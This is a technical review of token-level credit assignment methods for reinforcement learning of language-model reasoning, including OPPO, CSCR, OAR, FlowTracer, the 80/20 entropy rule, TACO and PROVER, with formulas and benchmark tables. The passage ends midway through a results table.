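A token's advantage can also come from comparing successful responses with all responses. If a token is more common among continuations that succeed, writing it must raise the chance of success. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_t)\,\rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose half of all continuations from a prefix succeed. A certain token comes next in 20% of all continuations and in 28% of the successful ones. The ratio is 1.4, so the value rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the token, and the token's advantage is +0.2.

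The probability of a token given success is unknown, so several methods approximate it by putting the correct answer, or other feedback, in the prompt and having the model score its original response again. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the model as its own teacher, training it towards the token probabilities it gives when it can see feedback on its attempt. As Li and colleagues describe it, SDPO uses the logarithm of the ratio at each token without tracking how likely success already was by that point.

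Their own method, OPPO, does track the value V, the estimated probability of success. It starts from the group's success rate and updates the estimate after every token, which takes one extra pass over the response. The correct update multiplies the odds, $V/(1-V)$, by the token's probability given success divided by its probability given failure. OPPO divides by the token's ordinary probability instead. In the example, the token's probability is 28% given success and 12% given failure, so the correct factor is 0.28/0.12 ≈ 2.33, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.7. OPPO's factor is only 0.28/0.20 = 1.4, which raises the value to 0.58 and gives the token a credit of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

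This error grows as success becomes more likely. For small changes, OPPO's credit is about $1-V$ times the correct credit, or a tenth of it when the chance of success $V$ is 90%. Li and colleagues present this low credit as an advantage because it concentrates learning where the outcome is uncertain. No extra discount would be needed with exact probabilities, because the ratio already approaches 1 as success becomes certain.

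OPPO also discards the signs of its estimates. Each token keeps the size of its estimated credit but takes the sign of the whole response's credit, before a final normalisation across the group. Applied to the true changes in value in the odd-numbers response, this rule would give the miscount +0.60, more than the +0.40 for the pairing that made the solution possible. If the estimated credits were accurate, throwing away their signs should make training worse. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it made training much better:

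| Version | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| OPPO | 76.0 | 49.5 |
| OPPO without the running estimate of success | 74.5 | 46.8 |
| OPPO with its own signs | 71.8 | 43.0 |

When OPPO used the signs of its own estimates, it did worse than GRPO, and its reward fell after about 150 steps. This suggests that OPPO's estimates are better for deciding where to make large updates than for identifying which tokens helped.

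OPPO beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks for both models tested. On MATH500, its lead was 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those over 1,024, which is consistent with OPPO removing noise that grows with length. But the AIME scores are oddly low. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured 69.2% for the same Qwen model before any training, more than any version reached in the OPPO study. Different limits on response length may explain this. If so, part of OPPO's gain could come from reaching answers within the limit more often. A version that used a 32-billion-parameter model for scoring did better still, at 51.3% on AIME 2024, but it also benefited from the larger model's knowledge.

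### Telling the model that it succeeded or failed

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang) tests whether hindsight probabilities carry the right information. The model rescored 400 responses to mathematics problems, unchanged, under two opposite prompts. One prompt stated that the solution was correct and praised it lavishly, and the other stated that it was wrong and condemned it. If the changes in probability measured credit, a token that became more likely under praise should have become less likely under criticism.

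Most tokens hardly moved. Only 8–10% moved noticeably under both prompts, and 91–96% of those moved in the same direction. Three other pairs of prompts, including correct and incorrect reference solutions, led to the same conclusions.

This is stronger evidence than it may seem. A token's ordinary probability is an average of its probabilities given success and given failure:

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = V(s_t)\,P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success}) + \big(1-V(s_t)\big)\,P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure}).$$

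The two conditional probabilities therefore cannot both be above the average or both below it. When both prompts make a token more likely, at least one of the resulting probabilities is not the conditional probability that Bayes' rule requires. Much of the change must come from something else, such as the mere presence of an evaluation in the prompt.

The largest changes were on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", and on full stops at the ends of sentences. There was almost no change on digits and mathematical operators. When the researchers let the direction of the change set the sign of the credit for the most affected tokens, training collapsed within about 30 updates. This rule reversed the sign for only 1.5–5% of tokens, but the model ended up repeating words like "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

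SDPO beat GRPO in all 14 comparisons that Li and colleagues report, but did worse than GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons by He and colleagues. The second study used much longer responses and gave SDPO only the correct answer as feedback, which may not be a fair test of a method that can learn from more detailed feedback.

### More credit for influential tokens, or less for sensitive ones

Instead of using hindsight to set the direction, He and colleagues use it to decide which tokens should get less credit. In their method, CSCR, a token's *sensitivity* $s$ is the larger of its two changes in log-probability. Tokens with a sensitivity below 0.05 have a weight of 1, and the others have

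$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s-0.05)}\right).$$

CSCR then rescales the weights to average 1 within each response and multiplies each token's usual credit by its weight. Before rescaling, no token's weight is reduced by more than 20%. Since at most about 18% of tokens are sensitive, rescaling raises the credit of the other tokens by less than 4%.

OAR, the method in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, gives extra credit to tokens that influence the final answer. It blanks out a token and measures how much the model's probabilities for the answer change. Tokens with little influence lose credit, and the most influential get up to three times the normal amount before rescaling. Testing every token made the training update 4.2 times slower. A faster version that estimates influence from gradients took 1.4 times as long as a normal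 update.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures influence through the model's attention. Its method, FlowTracer, treats tokens as points in a network and sets the strength of each link to the attention between the two tokens. It first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer. It then rescales the links so that tokens that don't lead to the answer receive nothing and each token passes on everything it receives. It sends one unit of flow through this network from the question towards the answer and records how much passes through each token. The 40% of tokens with the most flow get 1.5 times the usual credit.

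| Method | What it measures | Change in credit | Average gain over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR | How much the answer changes without the token | More for influential tokens, less for the rest | 2.2–2.4 on two 7-billion-parameter models |
| CSCR | How much the token's probability changes when the model is told the outcome | Slightly less for sensitive tokens | 4.7 on a 1.7-billion and 2.1 on a 4-billion-parameter model |
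| FlowTracer | How much attention flow passes through the token | 50% more for high-flow tokens | 2.2–4.0 on two models with two length limits |

OAR measures how a token affects the answer, while CSCR measures how a verdict affects the token's probability, so the two are not exact opposites. For example, a digit can determine the answer yet remain just as probable after praise, and both methods could then favour it over "Wait".

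FlowTracer is harder to reconcile with CSCR, which reduces the credit of many sentence-ending full stops. Many high-flow tokens in FlowTracer are punctuation marks and line breaks, where the model appears to gather information from the preceding text. When Dong and colleagues selected only among these delimiters, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.8%, compared with 39.4% for the full method, 37.6% when they selected only among words and other content, and 37.1% for GRPO. Most of FlowTracer's gain in this setting therefore came from extra credit for delimiters.

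An experiment in the CSCR study supports the same conclusion. Mildly increasing the credit of sensitive tokens also outperformed GRPO, although decreasing it worked better. If GRPO gave these tokens too much credit, giving them more should have reduced performance.

Uneven weights alone do not explain the gains. In the OAR study, random weights did not help, averaging 51.1% against GRPO's 51.3% on one model and 56.8% against 57.3% on another. In the FlowTracer study, extra credit for random tokens changed the two Qwen models' average math accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.6 points. The extra credit helped more on Countdown, a number puzzle, but by only 2.4 points, compared with FlowTracer's 10.6.

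However, a weight that depends on the chosen token can change training in ways unrelated to better credit. In the earlier two-token example, the model chooses between "So" and "Thus" after a good opening, and either word receives an average credit of +0.4. Under uniform credit, the expected update is zero. If "So" has a weight of 1.5 and "Thus" a weight of 0.5, the expected update to the logit of "So" is

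$$0.25 \times (1.5 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = +0.10.$$

After a bad opening, it is −0.10. The model therefore learns a systematic preference between words that make no difference to success. Subtracting the value of the prefix before applying the weights would avoid this, but none of the three methods does so. A weight that depends only on the prefix would also avoid it, because it scales both words equally.

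The weights can also change the size of the update. A near-certain token adds little to the gradient, so moving credit from "Wait" to a predictable digit probably makes the update smaller, even if the average weight stays at 1. But giving more credit to sensitive tokens would make the update larger, and that also beat GRPO. GRPO may also have been a weak comparison. In the CSCR study, it raised the smaller model's average by only 1.3 points over the untrained model. Averaging 32 answers per question reduces the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs.

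All three methods are also sensitive to how strongly they reweight. CSCR collapsed when sensitive tokens could lose 50% of their credit instead of 20%. FlowTracer fell below GRPO when high-flow tokens received twice the usual credit, and did worse still when credit was proportional to flow. A version of OAR that scaled each token's credit in proportion to its influence reached 85.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 90.5% for GRPO. This suggests that none of these scores is close to the true advantage, since relying more heavily on an accurate score should not do this much damage.

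### Influence on an answer and credit for a reward

Blanking out a token measures its influence relative to a gap in the text, while its credit, or advantage, is relative to what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose the model has worked out that the answer is 2,500 and is about to copy it. Removing the 5 may change the answer completely, so the digit has a large influence. But if the model writes that digit 99.9% of the time, its advantage is at most 0.001.

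Delimiters show the same difference. Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in responses to GSM8K problems and had the model continue. Blocking high-flow tokens changed the answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow ones. This shows that the model's computation passes through high-flow tokens, but not that choosing a comma over a full stop affects the chance of success.

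Influence also doesn't distinguish help from harm, since a misstep that leads to a wrong answer can be as influential as an insight that leads to a correct one. OAR and FlowTracer take the sign of each token's credit from the whole response, so they can reinforce an influential mistake in a correct response more strongly than uniform credit would.

Low influence is more informative than high influence. The OAR paper notes that blanking out a token changes the probability of a correct answer by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the answer distributions before and after. With $I = 0.02$, the limit is 10 percentage points. A token with almost no influence therefore matters little, at least compared with a blank. This is a reason to reduce credit for such tokens, but not to increase it for influential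 ones.

Ielanskyi and colleagues make the same distinction between *attribution*, which explains how a response came about, and credit assignment, which concerns "what contributed to getting this reward". They compared several scores with the usual reference, values estimated from sampled continuations. RREDCoT matched the sampled values best, especially late in a response, while two attribution scores mainly matched each other. They argue that weighting tokens by attribution is redundant, because gradient descent already makes larger changes where attribution scores are high.

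OAR's gains suggest that this conclusion is too strong, and its scores carry some information about credit. The paper replaced single tokens in correct responses with the model's second choice and had the model finish the solution. OAR's scores were much more reliable than entropy at identifying the tokens whose replacement made the answer wrong. This test uses a realistic alternative instead of leaving a gap, so it is closer to measuring credit. But it relies on one continuation per token, always taking the most probable next token, and it covers only correct responses.

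## Training only on selected tokens

Entropy did worse than OAR's scores in that test, but it takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. The simplest way to use entropy is to select a minority of tokens by it and leave the rest out of the update. Other methods select tokens by their probability, or by probability and entropy together.

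### Entropy as a sign of a decision

The entropy of the model's choice at prefix $s_t$ is

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model has three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If it has two with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Entropy describes the choice, so it is the same whichever token the model picks. A token's *surprisal*, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, does depend on the pick. In the second case it is 0.02 for the common token and 3.9 for the rare one. Entropy is the average surprisal.

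Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had entropy above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect one piece of reasoning to the next. Word endings and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. They concluded that high-entropy tokens are forks where the model chooses a direction, and that the model follows that direction in the remaining tokens. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found mostly connectives and function words at uncertain positions in another Qwen model and a Llama model.

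*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this without training. An untrained base model generated the text, but wherever its entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, a trained version supplied its preferred token instead. This changed only 1.2–8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained version's accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and substantially improved the other base models.

Low entropy limits how much a choice can matter on average. If a position has two options, and one has probability $q$ and a chance of success $\Delta$ higher than the other, the mean square advantage is $q(1-q)\Delta^2$. This is at most 0.02 when $q = 0.98$, but can reach 0.25 when $q = 0.5$. High entropy does not guarantee that the choice matters, because $\Delta$ may be zero.

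### The 80/20 experiment

Wang and colleagues then trained on the forks alone. They started from DAPO, the GRPO variant with uniform credit, ranked the tokens in each batch by entropy, and kept the policy gradient only for the top 20%. Each remaining token still received the credit of its whole response, so the method selects tokens without measuring whether they helped. Both versions trained on the same 17,000 mathematics problems with the same settings, including a maximum response length of 20,480 tokens. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

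| Qwen3 base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| 8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| 14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| 14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| 32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| 32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

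The gain grew with model size, from half a point for the 8B model to 4.1 points for the 32B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. Responses also became longer, which could explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the 14B model's responses lengthened most while the 32B model gained most.

In the reverse test, training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy made it much worse. The exact cutoff mattered less. The 8B model did about equally well with the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy, while the larger models did slightly worse when the share fell from 20% to 10%. The 32B model's advantage also held on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although it had trained on mathematics.

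### Tests on other models

Later comparisons found that the 80/20 rule had little or no benefit on small models. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three Qwen2.5 models. Averaged over six AIME and AMC competitions, the rule scored 11.6% against GRPO's 12.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 17.9% against 18.5% at 3 billion, and 29.9% against 29.1% at 7 billion. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported 28.7% with the rule and 28.6% with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over eight benchmarks and three runs.

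These results fit the trend with model size, but they don't cover the larger models for which Wang and colleagues reported the big gains. Both studies also limited training responses to about 4,000 tokens.

There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The rule then beat DAPO, but both methods scored so low on AIME 2024 that the researchers consider the result less convincing.

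### What happens to the gradient

The entropy at a position depends only on the prefix, so the token the model picks there does not affect whether the position is kept, except slightly through the batch's cutoff. The proof that uniform credit is right on average therefore still holds at every kept position. The expected update is the correct gradient without the dropped positions' contributions.

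Those contributions can matter. Suppose a solution has 50 calculations, and in each one the model has a 0.02 probability of writing a wrong digit instead of the right one, which ruins the solution. If it makes no other errors, it succeeds only 36% of the time. Yet the entropy at each of these positions is 0.10, far below the cutoff of 0.672, so the 80/20 rule would never train on them directly. Small models probably make more such slips, which could be another reason the rule helps them less.

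*Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drops tokens without changing the expected gradient. It keeps each token with some probability $p$ and divides the contribution of each kept token by $p$. This works for any selection rule that gives every token a non-zero chance of being kept. A fixed cutoff gives most tokens a chance of zero, and no reweighting can restore their contributions. Random selection adds noise, because the mean square contribution of each token grows by a factor of $1/p$.

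In five runs on Qwen3-8B, training on a random half of the tokens matched full GRPO. Wang and colleagues matched full training on a model of that size using only the high-entropy fifth of the tokens, but this is therefore weak evidence that those tokens are special. Their reverse test, in which training on low-entropy tokens failed, is better evidence.

Training on all tokens already draws most of its gradient from uncertain positions. Under the formula in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, a token's squared gradient length averages 0.62 for the three-way choice above and 0.04 for the near-certain one. If a fifth of positions resemble the three-way choice and the rest resemble the near-certain one, that fifth supplies 80% of the total. Dropping the other positions then removes only a fifth of the noise, so noise reduction is unlikely to explain a gain of 11 points on AIME 2025.

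Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration instead. The model's average entropy stayed higher when they trained on the top 20% of tokens than on the top 10%, 50% or 100%. This fits their explanation, but raising entropy by some other means would test it more directly.

### Uncertain choices that change nothing

A position can have high entropy even when every option leads to the same result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". Ielanskyi and colleagues call this the "trap of synonyms". The earlier choice between "So" and "Thus", each with probability 0.5, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. This is just above the cutoff that Wang and colleagues measured, so the 80/20 rule would keep this filler and all the noise in its update.

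Such positions appear to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the function of tokens in the text to identify those involved in planning the solution. Most of these planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected only variation in phrasing. *TreeAdv* (2026), which branches responses at uncertain positions, has to exclude spaces, brackets and formatting symbols because branching there rarely produces a meaningful alternative.

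*Reasoning Pattern Matters* uses entropy only to find candidate tokens. It then tests the candidates directly by substituting other tokens and sampling continuations to see whether the result changes. This test requires the extra sampling that selecting tokens by entropy alone avoids.

In failed responses, high entropy can also appear only after the mistake. *ACPO* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses to the same AIME problems. Entropy was similar in both until the first error, then rose in the incorrect ones. A rule that selects high-entropy tokens would therefore put much of the blame on the uncertain tokens that followed the error. *ACPO* instead concentrates negative credit on confident tokens and emphasises uncertain tokens only in responses with positive credit.

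*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that failed responses contain more high-entropy tokens than successful ones. Using a single entropy cutoff for the whole batch therefore gives failures more weight than they have under uniform credit.

### The pull of improbable tokens

Tokens can also be selected by probability, to keep unlikely ones from dominating the update. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that, if the network's layers are well behaved, the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.02 therefore has a gradient about 49 times as large as one with probability 0.98.

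They tested the consequences on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning logic puzzles. Updating only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating those high-probability tokens directly. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a probability above 0.75 in responses with positive credit became more likely.

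Yang and colleagues go too far in treating the other half as errors, because a token that moves against the sign of its uniform credit may still be moving in the right direction, as the earlier study of cancellation suggests.

The strong pull of rare tokens also balances the weaker but more frequent pull of common tokens when the choice between them makes no difference to the reward, as in the earlier λ-GRPO example. Weakening the pull of rare tokens makes the model favour the common token after a prefix that does better than the baseline and the rare token after a prefix that does worse.

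One of their two remedies does weaken it, by multiplying each token's credit by

$$\alpha\,\pi + (1 - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token with probability 0.02 keeps 71% of its credit and one with probability 0.98 keeps 99%. The other remedy updates tokens with probability below 0.5 first and then the rest, which takes more computation. On the puzzles, the first remedy improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance over GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the gains were only about one percentage point, and combining the remedies did not help further.

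Yang and colleagues also found that leaving out high-probability tokens made GRPO much worse on the puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the 80/20 rule, which leaves out mostly such tokens, and with the mask in *Segment Policy Optimization*, where dropping tokens with probabilities above 0.9 helped GRPO. Lv and colleagues got a result closer to Yang's. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 18.5% to 16.2% when they kept only tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The models, tasks and exact cutoffs differ, but a fixed probability cutoff clearly does not help everywhere.

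### TACO and errors in correct responses

Lou and colleagues' method, TACO (unrelated to the tool-use method of the same name), targets a narrower group of tokens. It reduces the credit of extremely improbable tokens in responses with positive credit. One such response contained broken formulas and stray words in other languages, including "Daisy", before the correct answer, and uniform credit reinforces these along with the solution.

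TACO sets a threshold for each position,

$$\tau = 0.01\,e^{-H(s_t)}.$$

A token whose probability $\pi$ is at or above the threshold $\tau$ keeps its full credit. Below $\tau$, TACO multiplies positive credit by $0.1 + 0.9\,\pi/\tau$, so even the least probable token keeps a tenth. Negative credit is unchanged. The threshold is higher when entropy is lower, because a rare pick is more suspicious when the model was nearly certain of another token. At an entropy of 0.10, $\tau$ is 0.0090, and a token with probability 0.005 keeps 60% of its positive credit. At an entropy of 1.03, $\tau$ is 0.0036, and the same token keeps all of it.

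The method raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks on all four models tested, in three runs each:

| Model | GRPO (%) | TACO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 44.0 | 46.6 |

The Olmo result is useful because much of the other evidence comes from Qwen models. TACO reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of tokens in positively credited responses. When Lou and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models for twice as long, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off and then fell with GRPO, but kept rising with TACO.

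Reducing the credit of random tokens to the same extent gave 27.0% on the smallest model, below GRPO's score, so the choice of tokens matters. However, TACO is not a detector of reasoning errors. If a model miscounts the pairs in the odd-numbers problem one time in ten, the miscount is far too probable to fall below the threshold.

TACO also discourages harmless rare tokens. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, a neutral token earns +0.5 or −0.5 before scaling, which averages to zero. If TACO reduces the positive credit to 60%, the average is −0.10, so the model learns to avoid the token in every run.

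For garbled text this is probably what developers want, but a rare token can also begin a good idea. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) argues for protecting such tokens because they help the model keep trying different lines of reasoning. TACO compromises between the two aims by reducing the credit only partially. Removing the credit entirely lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.1%.

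### Where the rules agree

Applying the three rules to the same tokens shows where they conflict. The numbers are the share of positive credit that a token keeps, with $\alpha = 0.3$ for the reweighting by Yang and colleagues:

| Token's probability | Entropy at its position | 80/20 rule | Reweighting | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
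| 0.2 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

All three methods reduce the credit of a rare token where the model was confident. They differ most on common tokens at confident positions, which make up most of a response. The 80/20 rule discards these tokens, while the other two methods leave their credit almost unchanged. At uncertain positions, the reweighting reduces the credit of tokens that the 80/20 rule treats as the most valuable.

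Lv and colleagues combine the two signals by dividing a token's surprisal by the entropy at its position. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they keep tokens whose ratio is between 0.1 and 7. When the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, they keep the common token, which has a ratio of 0.2, and drop the rare one, which has a ratio of 40. When the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they keep all three tokens.

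This rule beat GRPO by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points on the three Qwen2.5 models, and it beat the 80/20 rule and the reweighting. But Lv and colleagues used a different lower limit on the ratio for each model, and smaller models did best when the rule kept more of the predictable tokens. With a limit of 0.1 for all three models, the gains were 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points. They report using a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

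TACO's ablations give firmer support for using both signals. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full method scored 31.7%, compared with 29.8% using only probability and 28.5% using only entropy, which was about the same as GRPO. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), by contrast, found surprisal less suitable than entropy. Its method varies credit with entropy and the sign of the response's credit, and surprisal was a poorer substitute because a rare pick can have high surprisal even where the model was hardly uncertain. TACO looks for these picks to reduce their credit, but a method that looks for decision points would select them by mistake.

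## Finer credit against more samples at the same cost

Selecting tokens by entropy takes almost no extra computation, but sampling continuations uses computation that could instead generate more responses to each prompt. Larger groups of responses also reduce noise, without changing the algorithm. A method that relies on extra generation should therefore be judged by whether it beats GRPO given the same amount of extra generation.

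### What the same computation buys

Sampling nine continuations from the start of each step in a ten-step response adds about 50 responses' worth of text for each response in the training batch, as in the earlier estimate for VinePPO.

Adding eight more fillers, each with its own logit, extends the two-token example to this length. In one version, the chance of success stays at 90% after A and 10% after B until the last step. In the other, A always succeeds and B always fails. The numbers below are the mean squared error of the update, summed over all ten logits.

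| Use of the computation | Outcome open until the last step | Outcome certain after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| One response, uniform credit | 0.585 | 0.563 |
| One response, nine continuations per step | 0.074 | 0.007 |
| Uniform credit, same amount of generated text | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Uniform credit, same number of arithmetic operations | 0.044 | 0.042 |

For the same amount of text, the larger group is about six times less noisy if chance affects the outcome until the end. If the first step fully decides the outcome, continuations are slightly better because they give every filler exactly zero credit.

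The last row accounts for continuations needing no gradient pass. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, estimate that processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter for a forward pass and 6 for a full training pass. A token in a continuation therefore takes 2, while a token that the model generates and then trains on takes 8. By this count, the continuations use as much compute as 12 extra responses instead of 50. Measured by running time, the equivalent is probably between 12 and 50 responses, because generation produces one token at a time and uses hardware less efficiently than training.

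Longer responses do not favour continuations in this comparison. With 100 steps, uniform credit produces about ten times as much noise per response, but sampling at every step also takes about ten times as much compute, so the larger group's error barely changes. The error with continuations stays at 0.007 if the first step decides the outcome and rises to 0.52 if the outcome stays open. Length favours finer credit only if the method can avoid sampling at most of the steps.

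The calculation leaves out that larger groups are more likely to include a correct response to a hard prompt. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct response 66% of the time and so gives no update. For a group of 32, this falls to 19%.

Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did not noticeably reduce accuracy, though the model overfitted at 100 times. Developers short of training problems can therefore reuse them many times, which weakens one reason for extracting more from each response.

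### The best group size depends on the budget

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with uniform credit throughout. On the 7-billion-parameter models, they compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. For a given number of distinct problems, groups of 32 gave the lowest error. For a given compute budget, small groups were best when the budget was low and large groups when it was high. Comparing finer credit with more samples at only one group size may therefore understate the benefit of more samples.

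The study also shows how slowly extra training pays off. Tan and colleagues fit the share of wrong answers, $L$, to the computation spent so far, $C$, as

$$\log L = -k \log C + E,$$

where $k$ grows with model size but levels off. Their fitted constants imply that $k$ is about 0.047 for the 7-billion-parameter base model. Doubling the computation then cuts the share of wrong answers by about 3%, for example from 60% to 58%. If this carried over to other experiments, training the baseline for twice as long would rarely close a gap of five points. The curve describes longer training with fixed settings, however, and says nothing directly about larger groups.

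Many widely used improvements to GRPO keep uniform credit. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) classifies three common variants, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, as changes to sampling, clipping, normalisation or probability ratios. Such changes can matter more than token-level rewards, so beating plain GRPO is a low bar even when the budgets match. Teng and colleagues tested PRIME, which uses implicit token rewards, alongside SKPO. PRIME averaged 37.5% on the Qwen model, above GRPO but below DAPO and CISPO. On the smaller Llama model, it scored 19.2%, barely above GRPO and well below DAPO.

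### A baseline with four times as many samples

Shi and colleagues, writing in August 2026, provide a rare test of a much larger sampling budget. Their method, COMPPO, is a version of PPO that generates no extra responses. At each token, it measures how concentrated the model's attention is and converts the result into a weight $\kappa_t$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Credit then passes backwards through the response as

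$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\kappa_t\,\hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = \kappa_t V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

with the outcome reward added to $\delta_t$ at the last token. The critic $V_\phi$ is a small network that reuses the model's own internal features.

Over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, COMPPO finished at 61.4% on 500 held-out problems similar to the training data, and GRPO at 53.8%. Both used only four prompts per update with four responses each ("4×4"), a very small batch. Shi and colleagues then ran GRPO once with eight prompts and eight responses each:

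| Method | Responses per update | 500 held-out problems (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4×4 | 16 | 53.8 | 57.5 |
| GRPO, 8×8 | 64 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| COMPPO, 4×4 | 16 | 61.4 | 61.7 |

The larger batch closed nearly two thirds of the gap on the benchmarks and about a third on the 500 problems. The remaining 1.5 points on the benchmarks equal about three AIME questions, since two of the seven benchmarks have only 30 questions each. The benchmarks are the cleaner test because Shi and colleagues used the 500 problems to choose settings and to adjust training while it ran.

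The small batch was clearly a weak baseline, since it left the model slightly below its untrained benchmark average of 58.2%. But the control used four times as many responses as COMPPO, so it does not show that larger batches are the more efficient option. It also changed the number of prompts and the group size at the same time, and we can't tell from a single run how much of the improvement was luck.

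COMPPO's gain is hard to attribute to better credit. Shuffling the weights among tokens still gave 58.7%, compared with 56.4% when every token had the same weight. The average weight of 0.61 also shrinks the final reward to less than 1% of its size within ten tokens, so very little of it reaches the early steps of a response thousands of tokens long.

### PROVER

PROVER draws its extra samples at only two points. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, September 2026) applies it to models that act in an environment over many turns.

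The model makes eight attempts at a task. If one, two or three succeed, PROVER shows the shortest successful attempt to a judge, by default the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The judge can also search the failed attempts. It looks for a mistake that several failed attempts share, then picks the shortest stretch of the successful attempt, up to four turns, that avoids or solves the problem.

PROVER bases the credit on measured success rates, not on the judge's opinion. It restores the environment and the conversation as they were just before the chosen segment, and the current model finishes the task eight times from there. It does the same from just after the segment. If the success rate is higher after the segment, PROVER adds the difference to the usual credit of the segment's tokens. Otherwise, it leaves their credit unchanged.

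For example, if two of the eight attempts succeed, every token in those two has a credit of +0.75. Suppose two of eight continuations succeed when started just before a segment of one successful attempt, and six of eight succeed when started just after it. The segment's tokens then receive 0.75 + 0.50 = +1.25, and the other tokens in that attempt keep +0.75. PROVER discards the continuations after using them to estimate values.

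Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on three tasks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), buying a specified product from a simulated shop (WebShop), and answering questions with a search tool (SearchQA). The budget-matched version of GRPO samples one extra complete attempt for each continuation that PROVER samples. CriticSearch uses the same judge model as PROVER but uses its judgments of individual actions directly as credit. The figures are success rates in percent.

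| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | | | | |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
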